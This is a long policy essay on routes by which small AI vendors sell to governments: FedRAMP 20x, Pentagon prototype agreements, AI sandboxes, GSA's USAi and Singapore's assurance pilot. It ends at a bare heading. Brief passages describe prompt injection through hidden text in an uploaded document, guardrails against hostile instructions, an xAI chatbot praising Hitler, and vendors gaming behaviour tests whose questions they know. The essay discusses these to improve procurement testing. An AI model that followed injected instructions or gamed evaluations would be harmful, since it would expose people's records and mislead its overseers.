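FedRAMP 20x replaces most of the written explanation with Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them. One reads, "Information is encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification." Another requires the vendor to log and monitor changes to its service, and a third requires it to disable or secure privileged accounts in response to suspicious activity.

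To prove under Rev5 that it encrypts its data, a vendor would describe its encryption policy in prose. Under 20x, it might write a script that gets a list of every disk and database from its cloud host, checks the encryption setting on each, and records a failure if any is switched off. The script runs at set intervals and saves its results in a file that other software can read. An agency looking at the product in March can then see whether the disks were encrypted in January. Scripts can't prove every indicator, though. One concerns executive support for security, which a person has to judge.

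### The rules now in force

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, published in June, turned the pilot into a regular program. They have applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes them mandatory for everyone from January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027.

FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" and grades it by class. The requirements for proof rise with the class, as FedRAMP (2026) sets out:

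| Class | Closest older level | Outside assessment before applying | Automated checks per indicator | History of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | An accepted audit, such as SOC 2 Type II, from the past 12 months | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | By a FedRAMP-recognized assessor, in the past 3 months | One, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Same as B | Two, required | Six months, required |
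| D (not yet open) | High | Same as B | Four, required | 18 months, required |

A vendor whose new service lacks six months of results can still apply for Class C if it has the means to collect them and agrees to do so. Class A requires a vendor to address only seven of the indicators.

Even with automation, independent assessors still check the vendor's work. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires them to determine whether the vendor built what it documented and whether it works as intended. They must examine the technical measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. For the encryption script, they would check that it covers every disk.

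Vendors face more work than the short list of indicators suggests, because they must also follow FedRAMP's other rules. FedRAMP acknowledges that there are hundreds of these and that they expand the assessment "considerably," though it expects most to be quick to check. Some could be hard for a small staff to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that the deadline for giving notice of certain security incidents is now as short as 15 minutes. A twelve-person firm may have nobody on duty at night to meet that deadline.

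An agency receives an overview of the service, a record of how the vendor meets each rule, and regular reports after certification. The first two contain the assessor's findings, including any failures and disputes. The agency then makes its own decision about using the product, called an authorization to operate. Under a 2022 law, agencies should lean toward accepting FedRAMP's review, but they can still ask for more, as Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) explains.

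### What the pilots showed

Phase 1 ran from April to September 2025, and any cloud provider could submit. FedRAMP received 26 complete packages between May 30 and August 18, and it granted the first authorizations in late July, within two months of opening submissions. But reviewers finished only 13 packages during the phase, and a government shutdown then delayed the rest until mid-November. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*, a vendor's guide, counts 12 authorizations from the 26 packages.

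FedRAMP (2025) pointed out that the 26 packages it had received were more than its old authorization board had processed in the board's final four years. This shows demand, but it compares packages received with packages processed.

Phase 2, from November 2025 to March 2026, tested the method at the Moderate level. FedRAMP (2026) reports 14 qualifying submissions. The first three services received authorization on March 6, about three months after FedRAMP announced their selection, and six more by April 27. By November, ChatGPT, the legal software company Filevine and "a dozen others" held pilot certifications at this level, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). That makes 14, so probably every qualifying submission succeeded. But Phase 2 admitted only prioritized AI services, certain security and compliance tools, and companies that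 had passed Phase 1, so its success rate is a poor guide to how an ordinary applicant would do.

The regular program has a much shorter record. Perplexity, an AI search company, earned the first full Class C certification around the start of November 2026. By then, seven products held Class A certification, none held full Class B certification, and nearly 100 had begun the process.

### The priority lane for AI

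In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing security approval for AI chat services that federal workers would use routinely and that meet five conditions (FedRAMP, 2025). A service must offer business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, be available through the GSA schedules, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It must also have demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of agency technology heads.

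OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and three services had qualified by December, according to FedRAMP (2025). OpenAI had planned to finish by early November, but FedRAMP dates the certification to January 9, 2026, after the shutdown.

A small vendor could hardly qualify for the fast track. A company with five large agencies asking for its product is already well known in government, and the fast track doesn't cover specialized services such as a tool for summarizing claims. FedRAMP also planned to act as the assessor for the three services, a role it had never taken before. This presumably spared OpenAI an expense that small firms have to pay in the ordinary process.

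### Whether small firms gained

FedRAMP's accounts of the two pilots give no headcounts or revenues, so the evidence on small firms is mostly anecdotal. The most encouraging case is Meridian, which sells software for managing staff training and was among the first companies authorized in both phases. FedRAMP described its compliance engineering team as "relatively small" and said its simple product let it move fast. But a company with a small compliance team may not itself be small, and selling training software is a different business from selling an AI product built on an upstream model.

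Teuscher's submissions needed one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. That is much less work than a thousand-page plan requires, but two engineers would be a sixth of a twelve-person firm. Teuscher had also been through a Rev5 assessment and worked for a compliance software company. Compliance tools made up the largest category of Phase 1 submissions. Their makers know this work unusually well, and some sell help with it, so their success is weak evidence that a firm specializing in disability claims could do the same.

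Two changes should still help small vendors. A 20x applicant doesn't need a sponsor, and Class A postpones part of the cost. A vendor with a recent SOC 2 audit can get certified at Class A and then look for a federal customer. Once it has one, it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026), so it can put off the more demanding assessment until it has some federal revenue. But for claimants' medical files, an agency will probably want Class C, which involves more than 80 automated checks, two per indicator.

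A vendor that builds on an already approved cloud service avoids some of the work. The indicators leave out what the host handles, such as physical protection of the data center. But Teuscher found that a vendor cannot fully inherit any indicator from its host, because the vendor must still show how it configured its own part.

A certified upstream model should help in a similar way. OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization that covers its API Platform, which other companies use to build on its models. A small vendor that uses the platform can point to that approval for the model service. Since November 2026, each product's public FedRAMP page has shown which of its third-party components are certified (FedRAMP, 2026). The vendor still has to prove the security of its own accounts, logs and stored data.

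### A secure chatbot that gives wrong advice

Suppose a vendor's chatbot answers questions from people claiming disability benefits, and it passes all 46 indicators. A claimant asks how long they have to appeal a denial. The rules allow 60 days, but the chatbot answers 90. The claimant appeals on day 75 and is too late. The connection was encrypted, the claimant could see only their own file, and the system logged the whole exchange, so the chatbot still passes every indicator.

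The closest indicator calls for automated testing of changes to the service. A vendor could meet it by testing that the software loads and the login works, without asking the chatbot about deadlines.

Companies have a commercial reason to blur this distinction. In a statement Will quotes, Perplexity called its certification another step in its commitment to giving public servants "accurate" AI. None of the indicators measures accuracy, so a certificate should hardly change a buyer's estimate of how often the product's answers are wrong.

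Security and behavior overlap in places. For example, a sentence hidden in an uploaded document could cause a tool to fetch other people's records, which is both bad behavior and a data leak. One indicator requires the vendor to limit each user or device to the resources it needs, which would reduce how much data such an attack could expose. The certificate therefore gives a buyer some assurance that certain failures would be less severe.

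### What could carry over to AI behavior

Continuous checking would carry over best to safety evidence. A vendor could put a few hundred test questions to its chatbot every night and report the scores over time. If a new version of the upstream model began misstating deadlines, the agency could find out the next day, whereas an annual audit might miss it for months. The results would be less conclusive than those of a security check, because a script can inspect every disk but test questions only sample what people will ask. A chatbot that answers 200 randomly chosen questions correctly could still have an error rate as high as about 1.5 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence).

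FedRAMP's openness would be harder to copy for AI behavior tests. *Meridian LMS Now Listed on FedRAMP Marketplace with 20x Low Authorization* (Meridian Knowledge Solutions, 2025) describes how the company published its entire validation process. Knowing how a script checks for encryption does little to help a vendor pass without encrypting anything. But behavior tests lose much of their value once vendors know the questions, so at least some need questions that vendors haven't seen, maintained by the agency or an independent tester.

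A short government-wide list of indicators could set only general requirements for an AI system's behavior. Nearly every cloud service should encrypt its data, whatever agencies use it for, but the tolerable rate of wrong answers depends on the use. The list could require every vendor to report its rate of serious errors and to retest after each material change. Each agency would still have to define a serious error for its own use and set the limit.

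Reuse across agencies would be the hardest part to transfer. FedRAMP has not yet shown how well reuse works even for security. It says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but concedes that it lacks the data to show this. Reuse still makes sense for security because customers often share the same servers and settings, whereas a chatbot's accuracy depends on each agency's rules, forms and claimants. A second agency could save much work by using the first agency's test cases and record of failures, but it would need to test the product on a sample of its own cases before relying on the first agency's conclusion.

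## Prototype agreements outside the ordinary rules

A security certificate does not measure how often an AI product gives wrong answers. An agency can find out by paying the vendor for a limited trial. The Defense Department often pays for prototypes through other transaction agreements, which the FAR generally does not govern. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research at one defense agency, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. A small AI vendor can use them to make a first defense sale with much less paperwork, but the agency gets only the protections and test results that its officials think to ask for.

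### Who can receive an agreement

The legal basis is a section of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, usually cited as 10 U.S.C. 4022. It defines a prototype project broadly enough to include a proof of concept, a pilot, or a new defense application of commercial technology. An office that tries an existing chatbot on its own files could therefore use it. Officials must hold a competition where practicable, and the project must meet at least one of four conditions:

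- a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A small vendor bidding alone meets the second condition by being small, so it doesn't have to share the cost. A large defense contractor can also avoid paying a third of the cost by giving a newcomer a significant part of the work.

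A company qualifies as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has done no defense work subject to full coverage under the federal cost accounting standards, which are detailed rules for recording what a contract costs. Large, established companies can qualify. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit of the Pentagon's use of these agreements, classifies Microsoft as nontraditional.

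The department can award a production contract to the same participants without another competition if it chose them competitively for the prototype and determines that they completed it successfully. For follow-on awards above $100 million, a senior official must also find that this route is essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress. The law doesn't define success, and none of these steps requires a safety test unless officials have included one in their definition of success.

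### Recent changes in the law and policy

The administration wants the Pentagon to use these agreements more. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programs on the department's software acquisition pathway, a process for delivering software in quick increments. A month later, the president ordered a general preference for them in defense buying.

Congress has changed the law itself less. A 2024 act let lower-ranking officials approve prototypes costing between $100 million and $500 million, and it required the department to start tracking awards to small and nontraditional firms by December 2025. A bill called the FoRGED Act would go further and allow production agreements for emerging or proven technology without a prototype first. Contracting officials told GAO that this could attract newcomers but would need careful vetting, because the technology would not be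 tested in a prototype phase. As of September 2026, the section of law on prototype projects still did not include that change, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, which reproduces the current text. The section's only 2025 amendment corrected the spelling of an official's title.

The Department of Homeland Security had similar authority until it lapsed on October 1, 2024. Department officials told GAO in September 2025 that they were trying to get it back, but Congress doesn't appear to have restored it. The text in PolicyRisk's *Research and Development Projects*, current to April 2026, still gives September 30, 2024, as the authority's end date. Congress used to extend the authority through spending laws, but the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, updated in August 2026,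 lists no extension among the new provisions of the department's 2026 funding law.

### From a five-page brief to an agreement

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that finds commercial technology for the armed forces, awards prototype agreements through a standard process called a commercial solutions opening. DIU issued revised rules for this process in March 2026, in *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026).

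DIU first posts a short description of a military problem. The posting typically stays open for about ten business days and draws from five to more than 100 responses, according to the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How to work with U.S. DoD's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)*. A company responds with a brief of about five pages or fifteen slides describing its technology and finances. DIU judges whether the idea is relevant, unusual and technically feasible. It promises to reply within 30 days if it wants to hear a pitch, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us*.

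DIU then invites some companies to pitch, usually for about an hour. They must give a rough price, a schedule, and any limits on the government's use of their intellectual property. Officials also assess whether each company is financially viable. DIU may ask a company that gets through this stage for a full proposal, with a statement of work and a total price. The company negotiates the terms directly with an agreements officer, who can sign for the government. DIU can make awards in as few as 60 to 90 days, according to *Defense Innovation Unit* (2021), from the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department.

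This suits a small vendor far better than a $60,000 certificate it must buy before its first bid. DIU doesn't normally pay for briefs, pitches or proposals, but a five-page brief is cheap to write. However, DIU learns little about safety from these steps. Its standard criteria for briefs and pitches don't include error rates or test results, and a vendor can give a persuasive hour-long pitch about as easily for an unsafe product as for a safe one. DIU can add technical criteria or require a demonstration when it posts a problem, so a careful official could ask for test results from the start.

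Prototype agreements aren't always fast. Awards took between one and 16 months for the weapons programs that GAO examined. The Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always quicker, since the parties can negotiate every term. A twelve-person firm may have to hire a lawyer for those negotiations, unlike a large company that already has lawyers.

### Protections that officials must put back

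A standard contract comes with clauses that protect the government by default. One lets the government, but generally not the contractor, end the contract on its own initiative. Others can make audits easier and require the contractor to justify its costs. In a prototype agreement, officials have to decide which of these protections they need and negotiate for them. Some prototype agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent, which could leave an office without a tool it depends on.

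A buyer of AI also has to remember terms such as the right to rerun tests and to be told when the vendor switches its upstream model. The duties OMB imposes for high-impact uses depend on how an agency uses AI, so choosing a prototype agreement shouldn't remove them. But those rules exclude national security systems and partly exempt certified pilots.

By law, an agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally let GAO examine the company's records. But this requirement doesn't apply to a company that signed no other agreement in the previous year allowing a government audit. A small vendor making its first sale, the kind of supplier the government knows least about, would often fall outside the requirement for both reasons.

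This route therefore depends on experienced officials. One part of the Pentagon told GAO that it had turned down some requests for production agreements because it had too few such officials. Officials also worried about what would happen if these agreements became more common while the acquisition workforce shrank.

Of 18 Pentagon weapons programs that GAO studied, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts after the prototype. Officials cited better insight into costs and a lower risk of overpaying. In some cases, Army leaders had ruled that a program was too expensive for a production agreement. GAO's sample consists of major weapons, and its findings don't generalize. Officials considered existing commercial products better candidates for production agreements, so AI software may stay outside the ordinary rules longer than a missile would.

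### Who gets the money

The Pentagon's spending commitments under prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. Over the last four of those years they came to $62.9 billion, 90 percent of it for prototypes. Ten recipients account for more than half, as the vendor totals from GAO show when grouped by type:

| Recipients, fiscal years 2021–2024 | Commitments | Share |
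|---|---|---|
| Four managers of industry consortia | $24.5 billion | 39% |
| Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon | $8.2 billion | 13% |
| Microsoft and AstraZeneca (both nontraditional) | $3.2 billion | 5% |
| Everyone else | $27.0 billion | 43% |

The first row is hard to interpret. A consortium is a group of companies and universities that can compete for projects in a particular field, and its manager passes most of the money on to members. In four consortia that GAO checked, nontraditional firms made up at least 80 percent of the members and led about 50 to 60 percent of the projects. This is good evidence that these firms get some of the work, but it doesn't show how much of the money they get.

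About 94 percent of the money went to agreements in which a nontraditional firm took a "significant" part, which can mean supplying one key technology to a large contractor. The Pentagon had no figure for how much of that $59 billion reached such firms. Its database also named the consortium manager as the performer in 395 of 2,431 records that should have named the member doing the work.

The Pentagon also cannot say how often prototypes lead to production. It reported 48 standard production contracts that resulted from prototype agreements in fiscal year 2023, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts. GAO recommended that the department track these contracts and identify consortium members accurately, and the department agreed.

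Small AI vendors are especially hard to track in such records. The closest evidence on newcomers comes from two Army programs, where nontraditional firms struggled with government cost rules after moving to standard contracts. In one program the lead contractor helped them comply, which added two or three months, and in the other the lead contractor bought the newcomer. A prototype agreement can postpone the expense of ordinary procurement for a small firm, but the firm may still face it when the larger sale comes.

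### The 2025 agreements with four AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. The companies would develop AI "agents" for a variety of missions, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. OpenAI described its agreement as a pilot that could cover health care for service members, analysis of purchasing data, and cyber defense.

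The ceilings are a poor guide to how much the Pentagon spent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI. HigherGov, which compiles federal award data, lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, or about 1 percent of the announced ceiling, and shows that the Pentagon extended it by a year, to June 2027. If those records are complete, the agreement was a small trial that the Pentagon could expand.

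That is a sensible way to try an unfamiliar product, but the four companies are poor examples of firms that need special access to government. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) describes xAI as two years old at the time, but it was already offering its chatbot to the public and selling through GSA. A route designed for newcomers can serve such a company as easily as a firm of twelve people, because the law sets no upper limit on a nontraditional contractor's size.

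The xAI award was also announced shortly after a public failure, in which the company's chatbot praised Hitler. The Pentagon could get this safety evidence for free, and a careful buyer would want to know what caused the failure and whether it could recur. A prototype agreement can be a good way to find out, provided it requires the relevant tests, but the award alone doesn't show that officials ran any.

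### When success means delivery

Under DIU's rules, officials can declare a prototype successful if it meets the project's key technical goals, satisfies the success metrics in the agreement, or achieves "a particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. They can also declare part of a project successful before the rest is finished.

This flexibility makes sense for research, where the most useful result may be unplanned, but it is risky for AI. For example, a small vendor might agree to build a tool that summarizes service members' medical files for disability reviews. The agreement might require the vendor to install the tool by March, connect it to the records system by April, and train 50 reviewers by June. If the vendor meets those deadlines, the program manager and the agreements officer can truthfully certify success even when one summary in 20 leaves out an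 injury, because nobody agreed to count omissions.

Two production agreements in GAO's audit show how little a completed prototype can guarantee. The Army awarded Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, which then had hardware and software problems. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition for a redesigned headset. A system for federal background investigations had a prototype agreement in 2018 and a production agreement in 2021, although its managers had originally planned to deploy it fully in 2019. Neither case shows that the choice of agreement caused the problems, and purchases under ordinary contracts fail too. Pentagon officials told GAO that a well-written agreement can't make up for bad planning.

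The decision about whether a prototype succeeded matters more than the prototype's dollar value suggests. DIU had helped deliver 52 technologies to military programs since 2016, according to NCMA's *Insights From an Immersive Commercial Acquisition Program Fellow*. Their prototypes were worth about $205 million and their production contracts $4.9 billion, or roughly $24 of production for every dollar of prototype. These figures cover only successful prototypes, so the ratio for all prototypes would be lower.

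A production award can also extend a tool's use to people the trial never covered. The law allows a follow-on award for "continued or expanded use," and any part of the Pentagon can sign one after a successful DIU prototype. An office that processes disability claims might therefore buy the medical tool based on a trial in an office that used it only to find old files.

### Writing the evidence into the agreement

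Officials can use the same freedom that lets them omit protections to design a much better test than most catalog purchases allow. They should start by defining success before the vendor begins work. For the medical tool, they might require that no more than 1 percent of summaries omit a fact that could change the decision, and that text hidden in a file never alter a summary. The agreement should also state that good results elsewhere can't make up for failing either requirement. Otherwise officials could use the "unexpected result" option to excuse a safety failure because reviewers liked the tool.

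The agency should then test the tool on its own past cases, which the vendor hasn't seen. Reviewers should use it on live files only under supervision. They should also keep the log of failures themselves, because a vendor hoping for a production award has a reason to leave some out. Each entry should record the date, the version of the upstream model, what went wrong, and whether the reviewer caught it.

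Payments can follow the same steps. An illustrative six-month agreement for $400,000 might divide them like this:

| Milestone | Payment | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|
| The tool runs on the agency's system | $100,000 | Whether it works with real records |
| The agency completes a test on held-back cases | $120,000 | How often summaries omit important facts |
| Reviewers finish three months of supervised use | $120,000 | Which failures occur in practice, and whether people catch them |
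| The vendor makes fixes and the agency retests on new cases | $60,000 | Whether the fixes worked |

In this plan, the vendor gets paid for completing each step even when the results are bad. If payment depended on a pass, a small firm that needs the next payment to meet its payroll would have a strong reason to hide problems. The chance of a production award already gives the firm a reason to do well. Paying for each completed step also means a firm can afford to take part without first raising money to prove its product safe.

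A prototype that fails can still be worth paying for if it exposes a problem before production. The Army, for example, used a prototype agreement to develop a longer-range howitzer, and testing revealed that the upgraded turret and gun tube couldn't withstand repeated firing. GAO attributes the failure to immature technology. The Army ended the project and began considering existing systems instead.

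An agency with enough money can give the same test to several vendors. The Space Force awarded prototype agreements to four teams in 2023 to develop competing versions of a command system for missile-warning satellites. Maven similarly used small trial contracts with several AI vendors. Competing trials cost more, but they let the agency compare vendors and leave it with an alternative if its first choice fails.

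Before a prototype moves into production, an official should sign a written decision that lists the result for each criterion, the remaining failures, the version tested, and the uses the evidence covers. OpenAI's trial may now run for two years. A trial that long will probably outlast the model it started with, so the agency should repeat the test after any material change.

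## Sandboxes and supervised trials

A vendor needs an agency that will pay for a trial to get a prototype agreement. Several governments also offer trials, often called "sandboxes," to vendors that have no such customer yet. Officials use the word for two different things. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries a product for a limited time under a regulator's guidance or with some rules relaxed. A test environment is a controlled technical setting in which a buyer tries a product, and it changes no legal duties. MeriTalk quotes GSA's deputy administrator describing the need for a "safe, secure sandbox" when talking about USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying AI. USAi is a test environment, since agencies that use it must still follow the ordinary rules.

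A regulatory sandbox mainly helps a vendor work out which rules apply to its product and how to follow them. A vendor can spend most of a year in one without producing an error rate that a buyer could use.

### The EU's national sandboxes

The EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox for AI. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, according to the law firm CMS. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved it to August 2, 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Spain started early, and its AI authority used the experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Vendors in other member states may have no sandbox to apply to until the new deadline.

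The delay could leave small vendors little time. The same amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A regulator may take three months to answer a sandbox application, so if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and a vendor applies at once, the answer could come in early November, a month before the duties begin.

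The EU AI Act's formal rules on sandbox access are generous. Under *Article 58*, any provider that meets transparent and fair criteria can enter, and small firms enter free, though they may have to cover exceptional costs. A vendor can apply jointly with an organization that will use its product, so a city that wants a tool for processing housing benefits could join the application and help decide what to test.

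The firm and the regulator then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. Articles 57 and 58 set no common error limit, so a plan might involve measuring how often the tool misreads an application, or only examining whether the tool counts as high-risk. If the trial involves real people, the firm and the regulator must also agree on safeguards.

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the firm remains liable for damage its trial causes to other people. But if it follows the sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, authorities won't fine it for breaching the Act. Such a fine could put a small firm out of business.

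When a firm leaves the sandbox, the regulator writes an exit report on the firm's activities, their results and what everyone learned. On request, it also supplies written proof of the activities the firm successfully carried out. The firm can use both documents to help show that it complies with the Act. The text reproduced by Hannes Snellman, another law firm, requires the bodies that assess high-risk products to take them "positively into account," with the aim of speeding up assessments to a reasonable extent.

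Neither document certifies the product. Under draft rules from December 2025, neither has the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, the formal statement that a product meets the law (summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*). The rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them and supported their goal of common arrangements across countries (EDPS, 2026).

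Article 57 of the EU AI Act allows a sandbox exit report to be published only if both the firm and the regulator agree. Firms with embarrassing results will tend to refuse, so the published reports will probably look better than the full set. A buyer should ask the vendor for its exit report, and should wonder why if the vendor offers only the written proof of the activities it completed.

All member states must recognize participation in a sandbox anywhere in the EU, but test results from one country may not apply in another. A tool that reads Spanish benefit forms accurately could still make many mistakes on Portuguese ones.

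### The UK's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a British sandbox for medical devices that use AI. It is meant mainly to find where existing rules fit these devices badly. The pilot took four products and the second phase seven.

To enter the AI Airlock, a firm had to show that its product would benefit patients, was innovative, was ready for a trial and presented a regulatory challenge. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application*, firms paid no fee and received advice, but even small firms had to pay for their own studies and supply their own data and test settings.

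Phase 2 attracted 51 applications, 76 percent of them from micro and small enterprises, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). One of the seven places went to a tool from NHS England, a public body. Applications closed in July 2025, testing began in December or January, and the firms with the fullest trials finished in April or May 2026. Technical experts on the program still thought the testing period was too short.

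Only three of the seven products were tested on data. The other four took part only in "simulation," which in the Airlock means a workshop where regulators, clinicians and other experts discuss scenarios. A vendor that spent a day discussing its product could therefore claim to have completed the Airlock just as truthfully as one that ran its product on clinical records for months.

The most informative results come from TORTUS, a tool that drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Its maker tried two safeguards in controlled tests and then under real-world conditions, without using the output in patients' care. The safeguard that removes invented content worked in both settings. The one that guards against hostile instructions significantly reduced out-of-scope output in the controlled tests but had no significant effect in the real-world ones, because real users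 weren't trying to manipulate the tool. Buyers who saw only the controlled results would have overestimated the second safeguard's effect in real use.

The tool went beyond its intended purpose in about 39 percent of real-world notes without active guardrails and in 20 percent with them. MHRA doesn't explain why the rate fell when the second safeguard had no effect, though other guardrails may account for the drop. The remaining 20 percent matters more to a buyer, because a note-taking tool that starts to suggest diagnoses is a different product from the one the hospital assessed.

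TORTUS also achieved a precision score of 0.989 in real-world testing. Workshop participants thought such reliability could make people check less carefully, because they would rarely find an error. An agency that relies on staff to catch a benefits tool's mistakes faces the same risk, and could track how long staff spend on each review and how much they correct.

These findings are more specific than a typical vendor brochure, but they come from case studies that the candidates prepared. MHRA analyzed the case studies and discussed them with experts. It also hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the program. Woodnewton asked participants and staff how well the sandbox worked but didn't test the products. MHRA's *AI Airlock* says that the reports are not formal guidance.

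### Utah and Texas

The Airlock studies how rules apply, while two American states relax some rules. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. The agreement can reduce fines or give the company time to fix a violation before being penalized. It lasts up to a year and can be extended once.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, allows trials of AI systems for up to 36 months. During a trial, the state can't punish a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived. Participants must report every quarter on the system's performance, its risks and feedback from the people it affects. The Department of Information Resources, which runs the scheme, also negotiates technology contracts for Texas agencies. The department could therefore learn a lot about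 a product before those agencies buy it, provided it checks what participants report.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews some prescriptions, shows how a state can attach a test to a waiver. When the state announced the agreement in January 2026, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI worked without that check. Even if they found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be about 1.2 percent. A buyer should also check whether the state waived a rule that the buyer's own agency must follow, because a trial in Utah does not change federal duties or another state's law.

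### USAi, a shared place to try models

GSA opened USAi in August 2025. It is not the same as (US)AI, the Maryland vendor whose federal contract Konkel reported. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reported that USAi would start with models from four major AI firms. Agencies use it to assess performance and security and to conduct risk reviews before deploying anything more widely.

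More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026. MeriTalk reported that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, but Bordoloi (2026), citing MeriTalk, puts the number at 16. One of them probably confused "sixty" with "sixteen." The platform was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging agencies a platform fee plus the cost of their usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

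GSA promotes its platform as more than a place to experiment. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) quotes Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, as saying that GSA handles acquisition and testing so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key." This would save agencies substantial work, especially on security approval, but each agency is still responsible for testing its high-impact uses. GSA was also still developing its own testing methods. In March 2026, GSA and the federal measurement laboratory's AI center agreed to work on "clearer, more consistent ways to test" systems for the platform.

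An agency could also use the platform to test whether a small vendor's additions to its upstream model improve the results. It could run the same 300 past disability claims through the vendor's tool and through the upstream model with only a simple instruction to summarize. If the upstream model leaves out fewer important facts, the agency would be paying extra for additions that make the summaries worse.

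### Singapore's matched tests

Singapore has run the trial scheme closest to what a buyer of a small vendor's product needs. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organizations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, 2025). About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore.

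The rules required each application to be in use or in preparation for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. Five of the 17 products came from companies that sell to other organizations, as small AI vendors usually do. One was a customer service chatbot for public agencies and utilities in Malaysia.

Each team first decided which failures mattered most, then chose measurements, found or created test cases, and judged the answers. Standard benchmarks rarely helped much, except for detecting offensive or dangerous content. Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding suitable test data, even though they were testing their own applications. An agency that wants a held-back test set should therefore expect to spend staff time building one.

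One example is a test at Changi General Hospital of a tool that summarizes medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The tester compared the final output with an expert's answer, and separately checked whether the tool had extracted the right facts and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guideline. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell which step had failed. The foundation warns that a summary can score well overall yet omit a decisive fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report.

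Most testers used other language models to grade answers, usually with people checking the grades. This makes large tests affordable, but if the grading model and the product overlook the same things, both will look better than they are. The foundation found that experts were necessary at every stage and that organizations underestimated how much of the experts' time testing would take.

Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At an illustrative $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $7,500 to $15,000. Many small firms could afford that, and an agency could pay it for a few finalists.

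The price was low partly because the tests were small, most with a few hundred cases. If a product fails once in 100 uses, 300 independent test cases have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. If it fails once in 1,000, the chance is only 26 percent. Catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 percent confidence would take roughly 92,000 prompts, far more than the 10,000 or so estimated in an essay in the report by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of exposing such a failure is only about 63 percent.

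The organizers chose not to see the test results, so the pilot provides good evidence about how to test but none about how safe the 17 products were. The follow-on program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has the same limitation. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, participants publish how they tested but not what they found, and nobody certifies the product. Despite its name, the program relaxes no rules, and participants can keep regulators out entirely. The foundation charges nothing, but the testing firm may, and the foundation was still working on subsidies when it wrote its guide.

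AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the program had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. The 17 applications in the pilot and the 13 in the latest round would account for all of them. Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which could help buyers who can't judge a tester's competence themselves.

### Investors' confidence and buyers' confidence

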